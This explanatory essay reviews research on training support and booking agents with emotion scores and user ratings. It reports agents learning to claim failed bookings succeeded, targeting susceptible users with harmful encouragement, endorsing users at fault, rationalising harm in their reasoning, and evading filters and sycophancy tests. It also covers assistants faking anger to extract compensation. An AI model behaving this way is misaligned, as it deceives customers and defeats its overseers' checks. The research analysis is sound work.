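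People sometimes exaggerate disappointment rather than anger. In *Communication of anger versus disappointment in bargaining* (van Dijk, van Beest and colleagues, 2018), 39 students could express either emotion after a low offer, and they exaggerated only their disappointment. Their average disappointment rating rose from 60 to 74 out of 100 when the other side would see it, while their anger rating stayed just below 40. Expressing disappointment signals that an offer is too low, with less risk of provoking the other side. A company that watched only for suspicious outbursts would therefore miss some of the exaggeration.

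Whether anger gets a customer more compensation depends on who handles the complaint. In *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, Glikson, Rees and colleagues (2019) asked business students to play a bank employee and decide how much to pay a customer who complained about a fee. Both versions of the complaint were angry, but one had more exclamation marks and phrases such as "How dare you!"

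| Average compensation | Milder anger | Stronger anger |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Israel | $132 | $259 |
| Students in Singapore | $218 | $76 |

Glikson and colleagues attribute the difference to how readily people accept unequal power. In a further US experiment, participants who were less accepting of it gave more to the angrier customer, apparently because they found the anger threatening, while those who were more accepting gave that customer less because they found the anger inappropriate. When the researchers reduced the threat, even the less accepting participants gave more to the milder customer.

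An AI agent has no career to protect, but an emotion reward gives it a similar incentive to give in to threats, because it loses reward for as long as the customer stays angry. Ng and colleagues found that very aggressive simulated customers could push agents into being too accommodating even without such training.

Faking anger has drawbacks that probably discourage many people. In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), people who showed anger they didn't feel met tougher demands because the other side trusted them less. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* found that false anger brought little immediate benefit and a lasting disadvantage. *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* found that it also made people who faked it feel guilty. A customer who asks an AI assistant to handle a complaint doesn't have to act angry and perhaps feels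 less guilty. The assistant can also write an angry message as easily as a polite one.

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) gives some idea of what might happen. In the study, AI buyers and sellers negotiated over 350 products, and each side was instructed to display a particular emotion. Sellers lowered their prices fastest for angry buyers, by an average of 12.7% of the retail price per round, compared with 4.5% for happy buyers. But angry buyers reached a deal in only 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 28.91% for happy buyers, mostly because they rejected the sellers' offers. Both deal rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of the negotiations.

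Anger is less risky in a complaint than in a purchase, because a customer who has already paid can reject one voucher and ask for a larger one, while a buyer who rejects every offer doesn't get the product. An assistant could also display anger during the negotiation and then accept a good offer, which the angry buyers almost never did.

This tactic would be especially effective if the agent were rewarded for the change in mood. Suppose a mildly annoyed customer's mood, honestly expressed, would rise from −0.1 to +0.4 during the call, earning the agent 0.5. If the customer's assistant instead pretends to be furious at −0.8 and becomes content at +0.4 after receiving a voucher, the agent earns 1.2. Training would then reinforce giving vouchers, and customers would learn to use assistants that pretend to be furious at the start of a call.

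### The case for soothing

A supporter of emotion rewards can reply that soothing customers is part of the job. A furious customer may leave out the order number, describe the wrong fault or hang up before the agent finds the answer. Calming that customer would make the problem easier to solve.

Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this possibility in a more general version of their model, in which the worker puts some effort into both tasks. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate for the measured task is:

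α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on soothing, the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on solving. C₂₂ is how quickly solving becomes harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is how quickly one task becomes harder as the worker does more of the other, and it is negative if soothing makes solving easier. Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 3. If C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is +0.5, the best rate is −0.5, so the company should discourage soothing. If the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is +2.5, so the company should reward soothing by more than its direct value. Much of the dispute about emotion rewards is therefore about whether C₁₂ is positive or negative.

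An example from *EIBench* suggests that soothing a customer can go together with solving the problem. A simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, although the company's limit is 14, and threatens to leave bad reviews. The untrained model repeats the rule at every turn, leaves the customer angrier and scores −0.81. The model trained on the benchmark's emotion reward acknowledges the customer's feelings, asks what is wrong with the purchase and offers a remedy that the company's rules permit. The customer accepts, and the model scores +0.38. Asking what was wrong both soothes the customer and helps solve the problem. However, this is a single example that the developers chose, and the customer is a language model.

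Ng and colleagues provide broader evidence that agents can serve customers well without buying their goodwill. They trained a small model on examples of well-handled complaints, then on pairs of better and worse replies. Its average score for handling complaints rose from 2.95 to 3.58 out of 5, and the share of simulated customers who accepted its solution rose from 79% to 96%, while its average compensation offer fell by 48%. But the researchers chose the training examples for the quality of the service, so the result doesn't establish that an emotion reward would have produced the same behaviour.

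The effort model can include the benefit of soothing. Suppose an upset customer explains the problem so badly that the agent's chance of solving it falls by 40%, and one step of soothing removes this handicap. An agent that never soothes then solves 51% of problems, while one that spends one step on soothing and seven on solving solves 79%. The emotion-trained agent does better than the one that never soothes if at least 56% of customers can see the result. But when only one customer in five can see it, the emotion reward leads the agent to spend six steps on soothing, although one is enough to remove the handicap.

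## What did agents learn when trained on simulated customers' emotions?

If the effort model is roughly right, an agent trained only on emotion should please customers more while solving fewer of their problems, at least when customers can't see the result. Researchers have tested something close to this on a booking agent, because software can check whether a booking succeeded. But the best-known emotion reward comes from emotional support, where the job is mostly to make the user feel better.

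### A booking agent with two rewards

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* presents LUSTER, an agent that answers questions about trains, hotels, restaurants and similar services and makes bookings. It comes from the same research group as Feng and colleagues' booking agent. LUSTER first learned to imitate human operators in 8,438 conversations. At each turn it writes down the customer's apparent emotion, the customer's requirements and what the database contains. It then chooses an action and a tone, such as apologetic or enthusiastic, and writes the reply.

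Reinforcement learning came next. The emotion reward compared the simulated customer's reactions to six candidate replies, and a separate success reward used the same points as the group's earlier agent. Two additional networks estimated how much each reply improved the expected total. The full reward was:

reward for a reply = 0.1 · A + r

Here A is the estimated improvement in the success total, and r is the emotion reward. Success and failure are 120 points apart, so a reply that raises the chance of success by about eight percentage points earns as much as one whose emotion reward is one standard deviation above the average candidate's.

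The researchers tested each version in 3,000 simulated conversations. A conversation succeeded if the agent gave the requested information, found something that met the customer's requirements and completed any booking. Sentiment is the customer's average emotion over the conversation, from −1 to +1. Content errors are details that the agent planned to mention but left out, or mentioned without planning to. The researchers trained one set of agents from Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, and another from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

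| Training | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Llama: errors | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment | Phi: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% | 47.2% | 0.299 | 1.73% |
| Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Then emotion reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Then success reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
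| Then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

On Llama, training with the emotion reward alone produced the happiest simulated customers and the fewest completed tasks. The drop in task success was more than four times its standard error, counting only the variation between test conversations. The paper suggests that the agent could please the simulated customer even with invented or incomplete information. But content errors rose by only about half a percentage point, and an agent can also fail by choosing the wrong hotel or never completing the booking.

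With Phi, however, the emotion reward alone raised success from 47.2% to 49.8%, a significant improvement on imitation alone, and also raised sentiment. The researchers suspect that training on emotion alone is less stable and that different models exploit the reward in different ways. Phi also started with a lower success rate, so it may have made more mistakes that visibly annoyed the customer, and correcting those would raise both numbers. Nobody has tested that explanation. With one result in each direction, the experiment shows that an emotion reward can reduce task success, but not that it usually does.

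The emotion reward counted only the customer's next reaction, so some of the damage seen with Llama may also come from this short horizon rather than from the use of emotion.

Training with both rewards produced the highest task success on both models, which the paper cites as a sign that the rewards complement each other. Most of that gain came from the success reward. Adding the emotion reward raised success by 1.1 points on Llama and 0.4 on Phi, and both differences are smaller than their standard errors. Sentiment rose slightly on Llama and fell slightly on Phi. When paired with a reliable success reward, the emotion reward did not detectably harm task success, but the evidence that it helped is weak.

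### People who tried the booking agents

LUSTER is one of the few emotion-trained agents that people have used. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, talked to an agent to achieve an invented goal, such as finding a particular kind of restaurant. They then reported whether the agent had provided everything they needed and rated how they felt on a five-point scale.

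LUSTER scored 0.909 for perceived success and 4.22 for sentiment. The version trained by imitation alone scored 0.878 and 4.05, and the group's older agent, EmoLoop, scored 0.826 and 3.86. The paper marks both of LUSTER's scores as significantly higher than EmoLoop's, but for the imitation-only version it marks only the success score. It reports no significant difference between LUSTER and the imitation-only version. With 99 ratings of one and 98 of the other, their gap in perceived success is smaller than its standard error of about 0.044. Even the gap in perceived success between the imitation-only version and EmoLoop is only about one standard error if the ratings were independent, so the paper may overstate the significance of its results.

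The comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the emotion reward even with thousands of participants, because the imitation-only version also lacked the emotion labels and the success reward. Perceived success is also a flawed measure, because a participant who received a plausible but wrong telephone number would probably have answered that the agent had provided everything.

The conversations are more informative about what changed. The researchers used rules and a language model to count several kinds of behaviour in them, and experts checked the results.

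| Share of conversations with | Imitation only | LUSTER |
|---|---|---|
| A clarifying question | 53.1% | 72.7% |
| An apology and an attempt at repair | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| A warm closing | 10.2% | 22.2% |
| Signs of user satisfaction | 54.1% | 69.7% |

The largest change, in percentage points, was in clarifying questions, which usually help an agent solve the problem. Apologies barely increased, which is evidence against the simplest prediction, that an agent with an emotion reward will mainly learn to say sorry. Warm closings also became more frequent, but this is harder to interpret because a one-sentence closing could raise a rating given immediately afterwards. Agents can also ask for clarification when none is needed. When one participant who already had the information wrote "ok cool thanks!", LUSTER replied with a request for a travel day, a departure point and a destination.

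The group's earlier trial found larger effects. Feng and colleagues compared EmoLoop with a similar agent without emotional features. People reported success in 91.7% of conversations with EmoLoop and 79.8% with the other agent, and their sentiment ratings averaged 4.15 and 3.85. Both differences were significant. But EmoLoop could also recognise emotions and adjust its tone, so the reward was only one of several changes. The trial also included an agent with emotion recognition and tone but no reinforcement learning, and it had a higher success rate than a similar agent without emotional features (89.4% against 81.9%). Much of the benefit people noticed may therefore come from giving an agent information about emotion, without rewarding it for emotion.

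### A model rewarded only for the user's final mood

*RLVER*, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses the simulated user's final emotion score as its only reward. The user describes a personal problem, such as a conflict at work.

The simulated user is a language model, DeepSeek-V3, with a personality, a detailed background story and a hidden wish, such as getting practical advice or sincere praise. After each reply, the simulator works through a fixed series of questions about what the reply meant, whether it fits the hidden wish and how the user would feel. It then raises or lowers the emotion score by up to 10 points. A score of 100 ends the conversation happily, and a very low score makes the user leave.

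Tencent trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others. The average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply. The share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test. The other three training variants scored between 61.7 and 72.0, so the improvement didn't depend on one configuration. General abilities changed little. The mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, and programming improved slightly.

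The model's behaviour changed just as clearly. DeepSeek-V3 sorted the model's replies by the kind of support they offered. Praise became much more common, and deep empathy, which includes responding to a need the user hasn't stated, became more than eight times as frequent. Advice stayed rare throughout training. On a scale from −5 (solution-oriented) to +5 (empathy-oriented), the model moved from −4.5 to about +4.1.

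Tencent's researchers, who regard advice as a shortcut and empathy as the harder skill, read this as progress from "shallow solutions to genuine empathy". The untrained model offered bullet-pointed advice to people who hadn't asked for it, which lowered their emotion scores by about four points each time. After training, advice was still rare but tended to raise the score, which suggests that the model had learned when to give it. A language model that judged the support also rated the trained models' practical suggestions higher than the original model's.

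Of the 500 simulated users in training, 58 had a hidden wish for advice, 60 wanted to understand other people's behaviour, 66 wanted a critical analysis of what had gone wrong and 66 wanted help to reflect on themselves. Half of the users therefore wanted help thinking about their problem, yet the model still rarely gave advice or analysed the problem. Perhaps it found gentler ways to help these users think. But according to the paper's appendix, the standard simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply doesn't address the simulated user's goal. If so, the model could earn much of its reward by encouraging everyone.

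Results with a stricter simulated user support this suspicion to some extent. This user revealed less and responded well to only 33.1% of a sample of supportive replies, compared with 52.4% for the standard one. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when it was tested with the stricter user. Yet training with the stricter user from the start gave even worse results, 66.4 on the standard test and 44.7 on the strict one. The researchers suggest that a demanding user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. A company that simulated very hard-to-please customers to keep its agents from placating people could have the same problem.

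The "verifiable" in RLVER's name means that the simulator computes the score by a fixed and readable procedure. In mathematics, a verifiable reward usually means that software can compare the model's answer with a correct one, but RLVER has no correct answer to compare with. The paper reports that its scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. But DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to give the responses that this simulator scores highly would have scored well too.

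Even if the whole improvement were real, it would transfer only partly to customer service. The model's instructions describe the user as a friend and tell it to improve the friend's mood or bring the two closer. It has no payment to release and no company rules to follow. Feeling understood may be the result that matters to someone grieving over a friendship, but it isn't for someone waiting for a refund.

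### Repeating the experiment

In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Alibaba Cloud, later applied RLVER's method to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, in three training runs. The average score on RLVER's benchmark rose from 53.9 to 72.0, with the three runs scoring between 70.0 and 73.8. This 18-point gain is much smaller than Tencent's 66 points, mainly because the newer model started with a much higher score.

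The team then varied the simulated users the model practised with by how readily they disclosed details, how intense their emotions were and how much they trusted the model, which gave 24 combinations. They concentrated training on combinations in which the model succeeded about half the time. This raised the score to 79.2 with the same number of practice conversations. Training equally on all 24 combinations produced a score of 69.4, lower than that of RLVER's original method.

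Wei and colleagues also tested whether different judges would find the same gains. Three people who didn't know which model they were assessing read conversations from 100 scenarios and rated the support from 0 to 4. The original model averaged 2.3, the RLVER version 3.0 and the new version 3.5. This is the best evidence so far that an emotion reward can teach a model to give support that people recognise as good. However, the raters only read the conversations, and the users in them were still simulated.

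Other automated tests gave smaller gains. On ESC-Eval, which uses a different simulated user and a different scoring model, the average rose from 2.39 to 2.49 and then 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 4. On *EIBench*, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the simulator, the score rose from −22.4 to −9.8 and then −7.6, so users still ended up worse off on average. The version that practised equally with all 24 combinations improved on RLVER's own test, which uses the simulator it trained with, but fell to −40.6 on *EIBench*, far below the untrained model.

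In one of the team's examples, an illustrator says that her partner neglects her work. The RLVER-trained model tells her she is right and attacks him too, and her emotion score falls from 40 to 10. The new model responds to her wish for someone to take her art seriously, and her score rises to 98. An agent handling a complaint might do as badly as the first model if it agrees with a furious customer that the company is dreadful. The example also shows that a simulator can penalise crude agreement, although the new model's developers chose the example.

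### Users who want to hear that they are right

Even subtle agreement can cause problems. In RLVER, 24.6% of simulated users privately want to be validated, for example by being told they did nothing wrong. The model can't see which users these are, so it could learn to identify them, or it could become more likely to reassure everyone.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (a different Zhang from the one behind MICA) tested this at Tsinghua University in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026). They trained copies of RLVER's base model with the same kind of reward, varying only the share of validation-seeking users, from none to half. They then gave the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the writers to be at fault. The researchers measured how often each model told a writer that they weren't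 in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

The original model endorsed 34% of the writers at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left that figure almost unchanged, at 34% to 36%. With such users, it rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in their share. The increase was not measurably smaller when writers at fault asked to be told if they were wrong. Across the models trained where such users made up a quarter or half of the total, the endorsement rate rose by an average of 11 points with the request and 13 points without it.

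Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether the models had become worse at recognising fault. Let H be the share of blameless writers that the model endorses and F the share of writers at fault that it endorses. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well the model separates the two groups, and c measures how much it takes for the model to endorse anyone. For the original model, H was 61% and F was 34%, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seeking users from none to half lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ slightly, by 0.12. Applied to the original model, those changes correspond to endorsing about 79% of blameless writers and 50% of those at fault.

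So the model could still tell the groups apart. It was right about 64% of the time both before and after training, if endorsing the blameless and not endorsing the others both count as correct. But after training, its mistakes favoured the user much more often. In a refund department, such a model would wrongly blame fewer honest customers and accept more unjustified claims, and a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice the change. It also didn't show up on common benchmarks for flattery and empathy.

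The result changed when the model could see each user's wish during training. It then endorsed users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the others. Customers often state what they want, so this version may be closer to a complaints line than the version with hidden wishes. An agent could learn to agree with a customer who says "this is entirely your fault".

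Three-quarters of the effect on writers who asked for honesty remained when the researchers replaced the simulator's emotion score with a general rating of the conversation that didn't mention emotion or agreement. The rating model could read the user's replies, so the preferences of pleased users probably still influenced it. Five of the six usable models already released by other teams also endorsed writers at fault more than their base models did, even when the writers asked for honesty. For one RLVER model, the increase was 3.1 or 5.6 points, depending on the judge. These models differ from their base models in several ways, so only the controlled experiment isolates the cause.

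That experiment used one family of simulators, and its test was about personal conflicts rather than purchases. It also clears empathy of part of the blame, since an emotion reward without validation-seeking users didn't make the model more agreeable. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) defends empathy on related grounds, but with a reward for what the model writes instead of how the user reacts. A judge scores whether the model understood the situation, expressed itself warmly and met the user's unspoken need. The reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores:

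reward = 3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

If two scores are 1 and the third is 0.2, the reward is 0.43, while an ordinary average would be 0.73. Warmth therefore can't make up for misunderstanding the problem. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on AI companions, also rewards replies for how empathetic they are judged to be and how human they sound.

### How closely simulated emotions resemble real ones

All of these agents learned from customers simulated by other software. The LUSTER simulator at least learned emotions from conversations in which annotators had labelled the user's emotion. Feng and colleagues measured how well it predicted those labels. Its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.742 for positive, neutral and negative sentiment and 0.521 for the seven individual emotions. The reward uses only the three sentiment categories, so the higher score is the relevant one. That score is respectable,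 but it again measures agreement with what annotators perceived.

The simulated customers in RLVER and *EIBench* react according to written instructions. The *EIBench* simulator must not accept apologies or solutions too quickly. A generic acknowledgement may change the user's anger by one or two points, a reply that addresses the real concern by three to five, and an especially effective reply by six to eight. These rules are sensible and make placating harder, but they also mean that the developers chose in advance how much soothing improves the user's mood compared with solving the problem. If an agent then learns to address the real concern, this shows that it can follow the incentive, but not that real customers would react the same way.

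People also write differently. In the LUSTER trial, participants typed things like "Train day sunday." or just "Train.", while the simulated customer tended to explain its request in full. Success rates differed even more. In the 2024 experiments with the simulator, a plain agent built on a large language model succeeded 33.0% of the time and one built from separate components 55.6%. When people rated the agents, the rates were 81.9% and 79.8%. The human ratings come from separate comparisons, but the gap of more than 20 points in simulation had almost disappeared. Even the human trials provide little evidence about real anger, because someone paid to look for a train they don't need has little reason to be upset when the agent can't find it.

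Simulated satisfaction ratings have been compared directly with real ones, but simulated emotions have not. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research project, used 909 conversations in which people had worked with an AI assistant on mathematics or documents and then rated it. Simulators read the same conversations and gave their own ratings. Ratings from language models that were only instructed to act as users had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.34 with the real ones, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 for simulators trained on real users' conversations. Even the best simulator therefore accounted for only about 16% of the variation in people's ratings.

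Simulation may be hard partly because the training data for those simulators contain few examples of what pleases users. When a language model labelled users' reactions in real chatbot conversations, it found criticism in 14% of turns and praise in just over 1%. The other 85% were neutral, since real users mostly carry on with the task. *MIMESIS* (2026) tries to make up for this with scale. Its simulators learned from 21.2 million examples of what people wrote next in conversations, then practised 13 kinds of realistic behaviour on the customer service dataset ABCD.

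Simulated ratings can be useful for training even when they agree only weakly with people's ratings. Naous and colleagues rewarded a small assistant with their trained simulator's ratings, then tested it on 1,024 tasks with checklists of specific requirements. The share of requirements it met rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. With ratings from a simulator that was only instructed to act as a user, the share rose to 40.5%. Much of the disagreement with real users may therefore have been random error, which averages out over many conversations. However, the trained simulator had learned to judge only what a user could observe, such as whether the assistant had followed every part of an instruction. A user notices a missing paragraph immediately, as a customer would notice a password that doesn't work, but the experiment didn't include problems that appear later, such as a refund that doesn't arrive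 the following week.

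## What did agents learn from other signs that a user is pleased?

Chatbot users can often rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and their next message may also reveal what they thought of it. Developers have trained models on both signals, in simulation and with real users. Like an emotion score, these signals usually arrive before the user knows how things turned out.

Users give ratings deliberately, but they often show emotion without meaning to. Ratings therefore avoid the detector's mistakes, but a user can still give full marks to a false answer. Experiments with ratings test this problem, which would remain even if emotion detectors were perfect. Researchers have also trained models to sound warmer, without measuring any user's reaction during training, to find out whether making people feel cared for affects accuracy.

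### A booking agent that hides failures

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first controlled demonstration that training on user ratings can teach a chatbot to lie about its own actions. The researchers trained models in four simulated settings, one of them close to customer service. In that setting, a user asks for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, and the agent collects the details and calls a booking tool. The tool always returns an error that the user can't see, so the agent has to decide what to tell them.

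A small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played both the agent and the user. After each of the agent's replies, the simulated user rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers used the probability that the model gave to each possible rating, rather than a single answer:

rating = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

The researchers averaged the ratings over each conversation, then gave the top sixteenth a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. Training made the agent's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The updated agent then held new conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising. This method, a version of Kahneman-Tversky optimization, doesn't need two answers to the same question, so a company could use it with the ratings its users already leave.

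Before training, the agent almost always behaved properly, for example by telling the user about a technical problem and offering to try again. But the simulated users tended to rate it lower for mentioning an error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to leave the error out and claim that the booking had succeeded. In one example, it congratulated a couple on their anniversary and confirmed a table at a rooftop restaurant, although the error message included an instruction not to give false information.

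The agent also learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if the tool had not failed. An emotion reward would probably have reinforced the false confirmation too, since the couple had good reason to sound delighted.

This setting is harsher than a real booking service because the tool always fails, so an honest agent never has good news to give. If a real tool failed once in fifty attempts, the agent could usually please customers by making the booking. But it would still receive an error message after each failure, so it could learn to be honest after a success and lie after an error. At that rate, a million bookings would give it 20,000 failures to learn from.

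### Users who are easier to fool

In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll points out that every user in the booking experiment can be fooled, because none of them can see the failed tool call. Other tactics work only on some people. The researchers tested this with a therapy chatbot, whose simulated users described problems such as gambling, drinking or anger. Most users gave high ratings to good advice, but a minority gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Notes about each user described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

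Even when only 2% of users belonged to this minority, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them and behave appropriately with everyone else. In one comparison, a restaurant owner says he has been shouting at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. The model offers to explore the causes of his anger when the notes describe him as independent. When they describe him as trusting the chatbot completely, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

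A little arithmetic explains why so few users are enough. Suppose that, compared with good advice, encouragement earns 3 more points from a susceptible user and 4 fewer from anyone else. If p is the probability that the current user is susceptible, the expected gain from encouragement is:

3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4

Encouraging harm gains the model points on average only if p, the chance that the user is susceptible, is above 57%. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model can't tell which ones, encouraging harm loses it 3.86 points on average. But a clue that is 100 times as common among susceptible users as among others raises p from 2% to 67%, so training favours encouragement whenever the clue appears. The team's online summary, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the number of such conversations matters more than their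 share of the total.

The model can learn to target susceptible users from an arbitrary clue. In a follow-up experiment in which half the users were susceptible, the notes on the two groups differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another version, the opening information was identical for both groups, so the model had to identify susceptible users from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

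A service agent with access to a customer's order history, past complaints and detected emotion could in principle learn which customers rarely check whether a promised credit has arrived. Williams and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest that a low average rate of false promises could hide a high rate among the customers least likely to notice.

### Filters and tests that missed the problem

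The researchers tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing in examples from standard safety training, but this had little effect, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the agent could learn from them. This worked better in some settings, but no version of the filter worked well in all of them.

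The filter changed the booking agent's behaviour without making it honest. A simulated user was considering a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After ordinary training on ratings, the agent ignored the tool's error and invented a weekend pass for $50. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying anything. It still didn't mention that the tool had failed. A customer who is talked out of booking may never suspect anything, because they aren't expecting a ticket as they would be after a false confirmation.

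Standard tests did not detect the problem either. The conference version of the paper (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, where lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy when answering questions | Sycophancy when giving feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking agent | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
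| Therapy chatbot, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy chatbot, 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy chatbot with added safety training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The booking agent had learned to lie about reservations, but its scores had not changed, so a company that relied on these tests would have had no warning. The therapy chatbot with added safety training had the best scores in the table, although that training had barely reduced its harmful behaviour with users.

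Reading the models' reasoning would not have been a reliable check. When the researchers asked trained models to write out their thoughts before replying, the models occasionally described a plan to exploit the user. Much more often, they gave elaborate arguments that the harmful reply was good for the user.

### How far the booking result applies

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users. Repeatedly releasing such agents to collect ratings would have been expensive and, in some of these settings, unethical. They also accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, including the tool that never works. In their defence, they cite an experiment by other researchers in which models learned to mislead the real people who rated their answers.

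The models were small by current standards. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. But it might also be harder to train honesty out of a larger model, and this experiment can't show which effect would be greater. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two.

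The booking result probably depends less on the simulated users' personalities than the therapy result does, because real customers can't see a company's booking system either, and most would rather receive a confirmation than an apology. The more important difference is that real customers go on to visit the restaurant, while the simulated conversation ended before the couple could do so. The reward therefore never included their reaction to finding they had no table.

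### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, partly because of how it had used real users' ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. It said the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

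OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding a reward can do this even if the main one stays the same. Let w be the weight on user ratings:

reward = (1 − w) · main reward + w · user rating

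Suppose, in an invented example, that the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering one 2 points higher. The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once w, the share of the weight given to user ratings, exceeds one third. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights. The main reward played a role like the success reward in LUSTER, a booking agent whose Llama version completed fewer tasks when researchers trained it on emotion alone.

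Before the release, OpenAI ran the kind of checks a company might run on a new service agent. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. If customers liked a service agent in a short trial, that would be similarly weak evidence that the agent is honest.

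This episode can't show how much of the problem the ratings caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that ratings "likely" amplified the shift towards agreeableness. It hasn't reported comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

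OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This seems reasonable when the user can recognise a wrong answer. A thumbs-down is less reliable when the agent gives bad news that is true, as in the booking experiment, where users marked the agent down for admitting an error.

### Models trained to sound warm

A company might try to avoid these problems by training the agent to be friendly instead of rewarding it for the customer's reaction. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how such training affects accuracy. They first released the experiments in 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

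Researchers collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly without changing its factual content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, without using rewards or reinforcement learning. They asked the original and retrained models up to 500 questions from each of four tests with checkable answers.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their average error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but these averages better reflect the typical effect. Even the smaller increases matter, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

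The researchers then added personal statements or mistaken beliefs to the questions. The table gives the difference in error rate between the warm and original models.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |
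| A mistaken belief | 11.0 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These estimates come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. The result for sadness is clearer because the gap was 60% larger than for questions with nothing added. Anger made no significant difference. If the pattern held in customer service, warmth training would do more harm with a customer saddened by a ruined holiday than with one angry about it.

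Most models correctly reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026). A service agent could make a similar mistake by failing to correct a customer who wrongly believes that a guarantee covers water damage, even if it never says the claim is valid.

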